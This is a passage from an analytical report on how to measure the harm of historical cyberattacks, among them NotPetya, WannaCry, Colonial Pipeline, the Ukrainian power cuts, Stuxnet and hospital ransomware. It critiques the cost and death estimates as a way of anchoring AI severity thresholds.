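Crosignani and colleagues seem to have got from 1.3 points to $7.3 billion by applying 1.3% to the customers' profits, although the drop they had measured was 1.3 percentage points of assets. They explain in a footnote that they combined the drop with the number of customers in each size band and the customers' average assets and profitability. Their summary figures imply that the affected customers together had about $9.1 trillion in assets and earned about $560 billion a year. A drop of 1.3 percentage points of assets would be about $118 billion a year (0.013 × $9.1 trillion), while 1.3% of yearly profits is almost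 exactly $7.3 billion (0.013 × $560 billion).

The paper calls its $7.3 billion estimate conservative, so choosing the lower figure may have been deliberate. The higher figure isn't believable anyway. It would mean that more than 200 companies, some among the largest in the world, lost about a fifth of their yearly profit because one supplier stopped work for a few weeks. The statistical model gives every company equal weight, so small customers could account for much of the average drop. The largest quarter of customers hold about 80% of the assets, so applying that average to them exaggerates the loss.

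There is fairly good evidence that customers lost money, but only weak evidence that they lost $7.3 billion. If that figure is proportional to the measured drop, the 95% range alone would run from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The journal version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), kept the claim that customers' losses were about four times the direct losses.

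Adding $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion gives $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 prices by Halstead and Righetti's conversion. The $9.1 billion total is close to Bossert's $10 billion, but that may be a coincidence, because we don't know what Bossert was counting.

### Why $9.1 billion may be too high or too low

If Merck can't deliver a medicine, a pharmacy may buy a rival's instead. Merck loses the sale, but the economy as a whole may lose very little. Halstead and Righetti point out that the study doesn't subtract rivals' gains and counts some delayed sales as lost.

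The comparison between customers can count the same sale twice. Suppose A loses $10 million of profit because it can't deliver, and B picks up those orders and earns $10 million more. The measured gap between them is $20 million, although the two companies together have lost nothing. The study found some evidence that business shifted this way. In the six months after the attack, affected customers started 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than similar companies did. Those new suppliers presumably gained sales that the total leaves out.

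Money that companies spent on repairs is a loss to society as well as to the companies, because rebuilding 45,000 PCs uses labour and equipment that could have gone to something else, and no rival gains from it. Paying IT contractors doesn't cancel out this loss, since they have to do the work in return. Restoration costs would therefore be the most reliable part of an estimate of what NotPetya cost society, but we don't have separate figures for them for most of the eight companies.

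There are also good reasons to think the figure is too low. The study leaves out every Ukrainian company and public body, although about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, and it omits hospitals everywhere. It also excludes two large victims, the law firm DLA Piper and the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain, because the database had no suitable supply-chain records for them. Private companies may have suffered losses without reporting them, since US disclosure rules apply only to listed companies. The customers of those private companies would then be counted in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect smaller.

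Halstead and Righetti adjusted the estimate for the missing Ukrainian losses, allowing for the country's lower incomes, and got about $17 billion. They still settled on roughly $10 billion, because the errors run in both directions and nobody knows how far they cancel out. That is reasonable, but some of the errors are better understood than others. We know which victims are missing and roughly how many there were, but nobody has measured how much of the victims' lost business moved to rivals.

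Measuring damage in dollars also shrinks Ukraine's share of the total. Income per person there was a tenth to a twentieth of that in the other affected countries, so a loss that ruined a Ukrainian shop might add very little to the total.

### A rival figure built from Ukrainian losses

Halstead and Righetti also estimated NotPetya's total cost from Ukraine's losses. The country's finance minister claimed that the attack had cost 0.5% of national output, or about $560 million in 2023 dollars. Dividing that by an estimated 500,000 Ukrainian infections gives about $1,100 each. They then scaled this figure by each country's income per person. German income per person was 17 times Ukraine's, for example, so they assumed that an infection in Germany cost 17 times as much. The total across all countries was about $2.6 billion.

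Neither input is reliable. In the same article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary calculations." The 500,000 infections come from an anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company, who extrapolated from the large firms he had helped to recover. The method also assumes that every infected computer in a country costs about the same, so a computer in a dentist's office counts as much as one that runs a container terminal.

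The $2.6 billion estimate of the worldwide cost also conflicts with the company reports. In 2023 prices, the eight companies' losses come to about $2.2 billion. Adding the minister's $560 million for Ukraine brings the total to about $2.8 billion, before counting any other victims. The estimate could be right only if the companies' reported losses were much higher than their real ones. It is better read as a rough figure for direct damage that leaves out supply-chain losses.

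Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the larger estimate, although the heading of their discussion gives a range of $3 billion to $10 billion. Their $17 billion estimate, which includes Ukraine, falls outside that range. Their summary gives only "approximately $10 billion" for NotPetya and approximately $1 billion for WannaCry, so anyone who takes a severity anchor from it will miss the uncertainty.

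### Working out WannaCry from NotPetya and the NHS

For WannaCry there is no equivalent of the Federal Reserve economists' study. Halstead and Righetti made two estimates of their own.

The first estimate uses NotPetya's cost per infection, which should be an upper limit for WannaCry because WannaCry did less damage to each computer. WannaCry mostly encrypted data files, which experts could sometimes recover, while NotPetya made whole disks unusable. The calculation divides NotPetya's $10 billion cost by its 664,000 infections, gives the result as about $17,000 each, and multiplies that by WannaCry's 230,000 infections to get about $4 billion.

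The division is slightly off. Dividing $10 billion by 664,000 infections gives about $15,000 per infection, which would make the upper limit about $3.5 billion. The printed $17,000 fits a total of $11.3 billion, which is their conversion of the $9.1 billion into 2023 dollars, so they probably mixed price levels. This error is small next to the other uncertainties. A bigger weakness is that the upper limit is calculated from the NotPetya estimate, so every problem with that estimate affects it too. If NotPetya cost $17 billion, the same method would put WannaCry's upper limit at about $5.9 billion.

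Cyence's $8 billion estimate for WannaCry works out to nearly $35,000 per infected computer, more than twice the corrected figure for NotPetya. Since WannaCry was the less destructive of the two, the estimate looks too high unless the worm infected many more computers than people think.

Their second estimate starts from the NHS's costs, which researchers have worked out in more detail. A 2019 academic study by Ghafur and colleagues put the cost at £5.9 million. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care had put it at £92 million in 2018, nearly 16 times as much.

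Neither figure for WannaCry's cost to the NHS is wrong, but they measure different things. The academic study's £6 million is the value of appointments and admissions that didn't take place at hospitals and specialist clinics, and it leaves out family doctors and dentists. The department's £92 million covers a wider part of the health service, and most of it was for IT work to restore data and systems after the attack.

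Scaling up from one health service to the world adds much more uncertainty. Halstead and Righetti extrapolated from the £5.9 million to the rest of the NHS and then to the rest of the world, and arrived at roughly $1 billion. They have little confidence in the result. In a footnote they try a simpler approach, which assumes that the attack cost every part of the world economy the same share of its budget as it cost the NHS. This gives $4.4 billion from the smaller NHS figure and $68 billion from the larger one. The assumption is plainly wrong, because WannaCry hit the NHS unusually hard. But the same £5.9 million can apparently lead to a worldwide estimate of either $1 billion or $4.4 billion, and the gap between those two estimates is wider than the whole range that they call credible.

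We can therefore say with some confidence that WannaCry cost more than several hundred million dollars and probably less than $8 billion. California's $1 billion threshold is within that range, so we can't say whether WannaCry would have reached it. We would also need to know how much of the damage was to property.

### Why the older worms look so expensive

Some lists of costly cyberattacks include much larger figures. SoBig, a 2003 email worm that used infected computers to send spam, is listed at $65 billion. MyDoom, which spread by email in 2004 and flooded selected websites with traffic, is listed at $67 billion. If these figures were right, NotPetya would rank far down the list, and a worm that sent spam would have come fairly close to the "hundreds of billions" that OpenAI calls severe harm.

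The estimates for both attacks appear in a dataset by the insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who warns that its sources are poor. Many are popular media sites and company blogs that give no method and have often copied one another. Where sources disagreed, he took the highest figure, because he wanted to show that cyber catastrophes cost less than people fear even when the estimates are generous. That suits his argument, but it makes the dataset a poor source for what a particular attack cost.

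Damage estimates for the same attack vary widely between sources. At a US congressional hearing in November 2003, the figures presented for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For Melissa, a 1999 worm, one source in the dataset gives more than $1 billion, while the worm's creator admitted in a plea deal to causing more than $80 million in damage.

Many of the biggest early estimates came from one security company, mi2g. It used a private model that outsiders could not examine, and critics argued that it had a reason to exaggerate, since alarming figures attracted press coverage and customers. Halstead and Righetti compare its estimates with a yearly survey, run by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, in which hundreds of IT professionals reported their losses. Between 1999 and 2003, mi2g's figures for major attacks grew 46-fold, while losses in the survey grew 1.6-fold.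 If the survey's growth rate is right, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion in total, compared with $120 billion by mi2g's estimate.

The survey has its own gaps, because many companies never worked out or reported all their losses. But it asked similar questions each year, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the total. Halstead and Righetti conclude that figures from before 2005 could be ten or more times too high. Those figures are unlikely to improve, since nobody can go back and ask the victims. A developer looking for a historical anchor should leave these worms out, however high they rank.

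### Change Healthcare and the claim to be the costliest

Halstead and Righetti suggest that WannaCry and NotPetya may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. They compare them with other incidents in a 2020 review by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The costliest of these were the thefts of records from the US government's personnel office ($760 million) and from the health insurer Anthem ($376 million). The review predates the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare.

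Change Healthcare processes medical bills and payments for much of the US healthcare system. In February 2024 criminals hit it with ransomware, and pharmacies, clinics and hospitals across the country couldn't get claims paid for weeks. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put its own costs from the attack at roughly $3 billion for the year.

In 2024 prices, the eight NotPetya companies lost about $2.3 billion between them, less than UnitedHealth alone lost in 2024 from the attack on Change Healthcare. Adding the Ukrainian minister's figure brings NotPetya's known direct losses to about $2.9 billion, roughly the same as UnitedHealth's. Estimates of WannaCry's losses range from $1 billion to $4 billion, including indirect losses. If we count only victims' own costs, the Change Healthcare attack was therefore probably more expensive than WannaCry and about as expensive as the documented part of NotPetya.

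NotPetya ranks first only if the $7.3 billion in losses to customers is counted. A fair comparison would need a similar study of the clinics and pharmacies that relied on Change Healthcare. Multiplying UnitedHealth's costs by four, as in the NotPetya study, to get a total of $15 billion would not be a reliable substitute, because the two disruptions worked differently. A factory that doesn't get its parts may lose production for good, while a clinic whose claims are delayed eventually gets most of its money. The clinic may have to borrow to pay its staff, and some clinics never recover every claim, but most of the delayed billions are not lost output. UnitedHealth also lent healthcare providers billions of dollars, which shifted some of the burden without removing it.

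Researchers now have better data for comparisons like this than they had for SoBig. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor et al., 2025) compiles 69 major incidents from 2010 to 2025, with costs from company filings, official reviews and regulatory disclosures. Such records cover a victim's own spending well but usually contain little about its customers. A company or lawmaker that uses them to choose a harm level will tend to get figures in the low billions, even for the worst attacks, while one that starts from the usual figure for NotPetya will get $10 billion. The gap comes mostly from whether customers' losses are counted, and the evidence for those losses is the weakest part of the NotPetya estimate.

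## Colonial Pipeline, the Ukrainian power cuts and Stuxnet: attacks that stopped or damaged physical systems

The harm from the 2017 worms was mostly lost sales and repair bills, so a dollar estimate captures much of it. When an attack stops a pipeline or a power grid, most of what people lose is a service, and the victim's accounts show only a small part of that loss. The harm from the attacks on Colonial Pipeline, Ukraine's grid and the Natanz enrichment plant has to be measured in a different unit for each. Measured this way, the attacks did less harm than their fame suggests, but they are still some of the best evidence that hackers can stop or damage physical systems.

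### How ransomware in an office stopped a pipeline

Colonial runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States, from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. Carmakal (2021), in *Prepared Statement*, gave Congress the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the break-in. The earliest sign of the attackers was a login on 29 April 2021. They used an employee's username and password on an old remote-access profile that didn't require a one-time passcode.

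In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial Pipeline's chief executive described the company's response to the attack. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. The company did not yet know how the attackers had got in or how far they had gone, and it feared that the ransomware would reach the computers that run the pipeline, so the control centre ordered a halt. By 6:10 a.m. staff had closed all 5,500 miles of pipe, which serve about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington DC.

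The pipeline therefore stopped because Colonial shut it down as a precaution. Every employee had the authority to stop work if the system seemed unsafe, and Blount told Congress that using that authority had been "absolutely the right decision." He may well be right, but we can't know what would have happened if the pipeline had kept running. The ransomware might have stayed in the office network, in which case the public would hardly have noticed the attack, or it might have reached the controls and caused a longer stoppage.

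Colonial began moving some fuel by hand within hours and began restarting all its lines on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after the shutdown. Some accounts round this to five days and others to six. The company reported normal operations on 15 May, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021).

The length of the stoppage also depended on how well Colonial had prepared. The US pipeline safety regulator had inspected Colonial's control rooms in 2020 and made a preliminary finding that the company had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting the line by hand. The regulator later proposed penalties of $986,400 and alleged that these failures had contributed to the national impact, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*. If so, the same attack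 could have caused a shorter interruption at a better-prepared company.

### Measuring the shutdown in fuel, prices and dollars

Blount put the pipeline's share at nearly half of the fuel that the East Coast uses. Thompson (2021) put it at 45% in *Hearing Statement of Chairman Bennie G. Thompson*, which opened the same hearing. That share measures how much the region depended on the pipeline, not how much fuel people went without.

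Colonial can carry more than 100 million gallons a day, so the stoppage held back roughly 550 million gallons, less whatever staff moved by running lines manually. On the day of the shutdown, the states from Virginia to Florida had 24.6 million barrels of gasoline in storage, according to official figures in Oil & Gas Journal. That is about 1 billion gallons, nearly twice the volume of all fuels the pipeline failed to carry to the whole East Coast. Stocks were 7% below the five-year average, and suppliers can't use every gallon because tanks and pipes need a minimum amount to keep working, but the region as a whole was not about to run out.

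Filling stations still ran dry because trucks had to deliver fuel from the storage terminals and drivers were buying faster than usual. Thompson blamed panic buying for the shortages in the southeast. In Hart Energy's *Will Colonial Pipeline Shutdown Drive Pump Prices*, Patrick DeHaan of the price-tracking company GasBuddy said that demand in some of the affected states was about 4.3% higher on 8 May than a week earlier. He warned that a rush to fill up could double or triple the length of any shortage.

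Suppliers also had other ways to provide fuel. Hamilton and Breul, writing for the US Energy Information Administration about an earlier stoppage on the same pipeline, listed the usual ones: drawing down local stocks, trucking fuel long distances, shipping it from the Gulf Coast and importing it. All of these cost more than the pipeline, so the shortage should show up partly as higher prices.

Economists at the University of Kansas measured how much the Colonial Pipeline shutdown raised gas prices. Prices were rising everywhere as the economy reopened after the pandemic, so the economists used daily prices in individual cities and a difference-in-differences comparison to isolate the shutdown's effect. *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (University of Kansas, 2021) reports that the shutdown added only about 4 cents a gallon in the affected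 areas, although national prices had reached their highest level in seven years. Attributing the whole rise to the attack would overstate its effect many times over.

Prices barely moved until the end of the stoppage, and most of the effect came after the pipeline reopened. The fuel's slow speed probably explains part of the delay. It travels at about 5 miles an hour, so new supplies would take more than a week to reach a market 1,000 miles up the line.

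Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage* reports that a leak closed Colonial's gasoline line for six days in 2016, and wholesale prices in New York Harbor jumped to their highest in months. They did not do so after the ransomware attack, partly because the world had an oversupply of fuel in 2021. Hart Energy reports that pump prices in Georgia rose more than 30 cents a gallon after the leak. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 4 cents, because it includes whatever else was pushing prices up at the time. But the two events suggest that the harm from losing a pipeline depends heavily on the state of the market, which is unrelated to why the pipeline stopped.

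Accounts of the attack often say that 17 states and Washington DC declared emergencies. The number comes from a single federal declaration, although a few governors also issued their own. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) announced on 9 May that its trucking safety agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), was relaxing the limits on drivers' working hours so that more fuel could move by road. The declaration covered more places than the pipeline serves. FMCSA's *Amended Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2021) added West Virginia two days later, and FMCSA's *Extension and Modification of the Amended Regional Emergency Declaration* (2021) extended the waiver in ten states from 4 June, almost three weeks after Colonial had returned to normal. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of the shortage, because it reflects how widely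 the government prepared for one.

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown caused modest financial damage. Vardhan and colleagues cite industry estimates of more than $25 million a day in losses, or about $140 million over five and a half days. A price increase of 4 cents a gallon on 100 million gallons a day would make buyers pay an extra $4 million a day, or $120 million if it lasted a month. Much of that money would have gone to other fuel sellers, so adding it to the first figure would overstate the loss to society. Either figure is about a seventh or less of California's $1 billion threshold, and little of it was property damage.

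The ransom is the most precise figure available but also the least informative. Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, according to Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* reports that the government recovered 63.7 of them. That is 85% of the coins but only 52% of their original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen by more than a third in a month. The final cost of the ransom therefore depended on the price of bitcoin as well as on the attackers' actions.

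The best measure of harm from the Colonial Pipeline shutdown is the amount of fuel that did not arrive, counted in days of normal supply and compared with the days of supply in storage. The number of drivers who couldn't fill up would be closer to what people experienced, but it mixes the effect of the shutdown with the effect of panic buying.

### Ukraine's power cuts in customer-hours

Power cuts are easier to measure than fuel shortages because households can't store much electricity, so a cut begins for everyone at once and ends when supply returns. Utilities commonly measure outages in customer-hours, the number of customers without power multiplied by the hours they go without. A customer is one metered connection, such as a flat, a shop or a hospital.

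On 23 December 2015, attackers who had spent months collecting passwords inside three Ukrainian electricity distributors took over the operators' control screens and opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours, according to Vardhan and colleagues, who describe the attack as the first publicly attributed cyberattack to cause widespread power loss among civilians. The attackers also wiped computers to slow the recovery and jammed the call centre's phone lines. The outages were short largely because staff could still operate the breakers by hand.

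The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a transmission substation in northern Kyiv and cut power to about a fifth of the city for about an hour. The attackers used malware, now known as Industroyer, that could send commands to the breakers automatically, whereas in 2015 they had operated the controls remotely by hand.

The 2015 attack would total 225,000 customer-hours if every customer lost power for one hour, and 1.35 million if every customer lost it for six. The 2016 total requires assumptions because the outage is given as a fifth of Kyiv rather than a number of customers. With about 2.9 million residents and 2.5 people per connection, a fifth of the city would be about 230,000 customers, or about 230,000 customer-hours for a one-hour outage.

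For comparison, a joint US-Canadian task force found no evidence that an attack caused the largest blackout in North American history. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a software fault kept alarms from reaching control room operators. The failure spread across eight US states and Ontario. The task force estimated that the blackout affected about 50 million people, some of whom waited up to four days for power, and cited cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone.

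| Event | Effect | Duration | Customer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours | 225,000 to 1.35 million |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city lost power | About an hour | Roughly 230,000 |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | Defenders stopped the attack | None | 0 |
| Poland, December 2025 | Operators lost control of wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant | No loss of generation | 0 |
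| North America, August 2003 (no attack) | About 50 million people lost power | Up to four days | About 240 million, if the average outage was 12 hours |

The last row uses the same 2.5 people per connection, which gives 20 million customers. The average of 12 hours is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if everyone's power had returned after an hour, the 2003 blackout would have totalled 20 million customer-hours, about 15 times the highest figure for Ukraine in 2015. At 12 hours, the total is nearly 180 times that figure.

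Neither of the Ukrainian power cuts would rank among the world's serious blackouts if hackers had not caused it. Equipment failures and mistakes cause far larger ones. Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues (2021) write in *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* that human error still causes most incidents in industrial control systems.

The 2003 blackout also gives a rough way to estimate the cost of the 2015 attack. It affected about 40 million people in the United States, or 16 million customers, who at 12 hours each lost 192 million customer-hours of power. Dividing the $4 billion to $10 billion by that number gives about $20 to $50 per customer-hour. At those rates, the 2015 attack did at most $30 million to $70 million of damage, and probably less because incomes in Ukraine are lower. The 2003 blackout cost roughly as much as NotPetya is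 said to have cost, and the 2015 attack, the most famous on a power grid, cost perhaps a hundredth of that.

Customer-hours have weaknesses too. They count a hospital the same as a holiday home, and an hour in a mild spring the same as an hour in a Ukrainian December. They also treat 100,000 customers without power for six hours as equal to 10,000 without it for 60 hours, although the second group is more likely to have frozen pipes, spoiled medicine and no working phones. A harm level written in customer-hours would need a minimum duration or extra weight for long outages to reflect this.

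It also leaves out other services. In January 2024, attackers falsified the temperature readings in a district heating system in Lviv, Ukraine, and about 600 apartment buildings had no heat for two days in sub-zero weather. If each building held 50 flats, 30,000 homes lost heat for 48 hours, or 1.44 million home-hours, slightly more than the upper figure for the 2015 power cuts. The attack probably also caused more suffering, but it is much less famous.

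### Attacks that cut off nobody's power

A later attempt against a power system shows another limit of the measure. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried to use a new version of Industroyer against a high-voltage substation in Ukraine. Ukraine's cyber emergency team and the security company ESET stopped the attack before it caused an outage.

The December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites did get through. Vardhan and colleagues, citing Poland's national cyber emergency team, report that it hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a combined heat and power plant. The attackers destroyed data and corrupted the software inside some of the control equipment, and operators could no longer monitor or control the sites properly. But the sites kept generating, so the harm measured in customer-hours was zero.

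On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on a satellite network that supplied internet access across Europe also cut the remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines, most of them in Germany. The turbines had a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts. They kept turning, but their operators couldn't adjust them remotely.

A score of zero accurately reflects what the public lost but is misleading about how dangerous the attack was, because a grid operator who can't control 11 gigawatts of capacity has less room to deal with the next fault. A better unit for these cases would be the amount of generating capacity that operators lose control of, and for how long. That unit measures exposure to harm, though, so it can't simply replace customer-hours in a definition of catastrophe. Estimating how far such an attack could have gone under worse conditions requires modelling.

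In Ukraine, the more technically sophisticated attacks also tended to do less harm, measured in customer-hours of lost power. Industroyer was more advanced than the method used in 2015 but caused a shorter outage. The 2022 version was designed for one substation and had no effect because defenders stopped it in time.

### Stuxnet and a thousand centrifuges

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Stuxnet travelled on USB sticks into the plant at Natanz, whose control network was not connected to the internet. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

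The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have damaged up to about 1,000 centrifuges. That was about a tenth of the plant's working stock, according to Vardhan and colleagues, and the damage occurred between November 2009 and late January 2010. Because this is an outside estimate and Iran had reason to play down the damage, the figure is better read as a plausible upper estimate than as a count.

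The attackers wanted to delay Iran's nuclear programme, so the most relevant measure is the length of the delay, which analysts dispute. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, though other experts were sceptical. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the effect was small, and that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that it then fixed.

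The estimates can differ so much because broken centrifuges alone would explain only a short delay. If Iran had taken a full year to replace a tenth of its centrifuges, it would have lost a tenth of a year's output, or about five weeks. A delay of 18 months would require large additional effects. For example, engineers who no longer trusted their instruments might have run the plant more slowly or put off expanding it. Such effects are plausible, but outsiders can't observe them directly, and they are hard to separate from the effects of sanctions and of the ordinary breakdowns that were common in Iran's early centrifuges.

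The centrifuges themselves were probably worth far less than California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage. If each cost $10,000 to replace, 1,000 of them would come to $10 million. Even at $100,000 each, which seems high for an old design that Iran built in large numbers, the total would be $100 million. Each machine would have had to be worth more than $1 million to reach the threshold.

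By contrast, unofficial estimates put the cost of the operation at $1 billion to $2 billion. No government has admitted to the operation, so outsiders cannot check the figure, and it may include much more than writing the software. If it is roughly right, the attackers spent at least ten times the value of what they destroyed, and possibly more than 100 times.

Stuxnet's attackers wanted to slow a nuclear programme without a bombing campaign, and the value of that delay had little to do with the price of the centrifuges. They also limited the damage on purpose, because destroying the whole plant at once would have exposed the attack. The small loss at Natanz is therefore a poor anchor for severity.

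Stuxnet is more useful as a measure of the effort an attack takes. Its makers needed four Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't yet know about, detailed knowledge of the equipment in one plant, and a way to carry the software into it. Vardhan and colleagues point out that the highest-stakes attacks all required deep knowledge of particular manufacturers' equipment. Another was the 2017 attack on the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which ended harmlessly when a fault made the plant shut itself down.

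Most AI thresholds concern how much easier a model makes an attack, so the effort that past attacks required matters. Suppose a model let a small team do the equivalent of Stuxnet for $5 million. If the original cost $1 billion or more, the cost would have fallen at least 200-fold, which would be alarming whatever the centrifuges were worth. But the comparison needs a reliable figure for the original cost, and the $1 billion estimate is unconfirmed.

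Attacks on physical equipment can take much less effort than Stuxnet did. Two in late 2023 needed very little skill, though they also did little harm. In November, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was reachable from the internet and still had its default password. Staff ran the station by hand, and water quality wasn't affected. The following month, an attack through the same kind of device left an Irish village without water for about two days.

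Harm did not rise with the attackers' effort across these cases, so Stuxnet can't serve as the benchmark for both. Stuxnet used four previously unknown flaws and cost perhaps $1 billion, but the machines it broke were worth a small fraction of that. At Colonial, the attackers got in with one employee's password, and the company's response interrupted a system that supplies more than 50 million people.

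### How unusual these attacks are

Vardhan and colleagues catalogued 69 incidents affecting operational technology, checked most of them against at least two independent sources, and sorted them into four types. The first is ransomware attacks on companies that happen to run physical equipment. The second is direct attacks on industrial control systems. The third, which includes WannaCry and NotPetya, is malware that spread through ordinary computers and stopped physical operations along the way. The fourth is tools built to attack control systems, which researchers found before anyone had used them.

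Counting the entries by period shows how the mix has changed:

| Type of incident | 2010–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware on operators | 0 | 6 | 37 | 43 |
| Direct attacks on control systems | 9 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| Malware spreading through ordinary computers | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Tools found before use | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All incidents | 10 | 12 | 47 | 69 |

Stuxnet and both Ukrainian power cuts come from the first period, when almost every entry was a direct attack. Since 2021, nearly four-fifths of the entries have been ransomware. The usual attack on infrastructure is now a criminal group encrypting a company's office computers, so the famous cases, in which specialists manipulated machinery, are a misleading guide to what is typical.

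Even among the 19 direct attacks, physical harm was rare. Going by the catalogue's descriptions, six were mainly spying or scouting. Defenders stopped one, the 2022 attempt in Ukraine. Another, at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may have been an employee's mistake, and the FBI couldn't confirm a break-in. Of the other 11, only five wrecked heavy machinery or cut off heat or electricity: Stuxnet, an attack on a German steel mill that badly damaged a blast furnace, the two Ukrainian power cuts, and the attack on Lviv's heating. Those five are about 7% of the 69 incidents, and three of them are the ones most people have heard of.

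The catalogue isn't a random sample, so these shares describe only the incidents that became public. Listed companies have to tell investors about large losses, which makes ransomware visible. A government that sabotages a factory has no such duty, and the victim may keep quiet or blame a faulty machine. Some of the growth since 2021 could also come from better reporting. But the catalogue focuses on high-impact incidents, so it is unlikely to have missed a direct attack that blacked out a city. The finding that large physical effects are rare is therefore more reliable than the exact ratio of 43 to 19.

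The Colonial attack is one of the 43, and it caused harm in a way typical of the group. Vardhan and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of all the incidents began in office systems and disrupted physical operations because the company shut down as a precaution or couldn't work without its computers. Halstead and Righetti built their risk model around worms that damage data, which account for at most five of the 69 incidents. They had good reason to choose these worms, given the size of the possible harm, but a developer that relied on their model alone would have no estimate for an attack like the one on Colonial.

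Lost production is the natural measure of harm for most of the 43, and companies usually report it in money. The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro lost the use of about 22,000 computers across 170 sites in 2019. It refused to pay the ransom, brought back retired employees who remembered how to run the plants by hand, and estimated its losses at the equivalent of $67 million to $84 million.

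Jaguar Land Rover had no such fallback when attackers struck on 31 August 2025, and its British factories stopped for about five weeks. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the stoppage cost the carmaker's British manufacturing operations about £108 million a week, or £540 million. It put the loss to the whole British economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. These figures are modelled, and £1.36 billion of the total is losses beyond the factories, the part that was hardest to estimate for NotPetya. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a ransomware attack on one carmaker did more economic damage than the Colonial shutdown, the Ukrainian power cuts and the destruction of Iran's centrifuges combined.

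## Deaths linked to cyberattacks on hospitals

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois count deaths and serious injuries as well as financial damage, and so does OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Past cyberattacks are little help in choosing a threshold for deaths and injuries. No public investigation appears to have shown that any of the five attacks killed anyone. Most of the evidence on deaths comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals, which can lose access to patient records, scans and blood tests. The best estimate is that attacks on American hospitals killed several dozen older patients between 2016 and 2021, or roughly one per attack.

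### WannaCry in English hospitals

WannaCry infected 34 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Another 46 were disrupted because they shared systems with an infected trust or took precautions. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) compared each trust's activity in the week of the attack with its activity on other days between April and June 2017. They compared the change at infected trusts with the change at the others. They valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million.

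Infected trusts admitted 6% fewer patients, saw 6% fewer people in accident and emergency (A&E) and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. The estimated difference in A&E deaths between infected and uninfected trusts was zero per trust per day, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more.

That interval does not rule out many deaths. The average trust had only 0.3 A&E deaths a day, so 0.1 more would be a rise of a third. The study's totals imply that about 28 of the infected trusts had A&E departments, and 0.1 extra deaths a day at each of them for a week would be about 20 deaths. This figure is approximate because the published interval is rounded, but WannaCry could have killed ten people in emergency departments without this method detecting it.

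The study also counted only deaths in A&E, so it would miss a patient who died on a ward, or one who died years later because the attack delayed a cancer diagnosis. The health service found at least 139 cancelled appointments for patients with possible cancer. Ghafur and her colleagues call mortality "a crude measure of patient harm." They compare their result with a study by Furnivall and colleagues of the 2016 junior doctors' strikes in England, which also found no significant effect on deaths. Furnivall's team thought that its study might have been too small to detect an effect, or that hospitals under stress protect patients by moving senior staff to emergency and critical care.

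A later study seems to contradict them. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that trusts affected by WannaCry had a mortality index 7.3 points higher in 2017 than other trusts. Such an index compares a hospital's actual deaths with the number expected for its patients, and 100 usually means the two are equal. On that scale, the attack could explain the whole gap only if a week of disruption had caused extra deaths equal to about 7% of a normal year's total, or nearly four weeks' worth. More likely, hospitals with out-of-date computers also had other problems that the study's adjustments for staffing and bed occupancy didn't capture.

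### The American estimate

A single attack on one health service gives researchers few deaths to study. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) combines many attacks in the United States, linking a database of hospital ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier manuscript by the same three economists (McGlave and colleagues) counts 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

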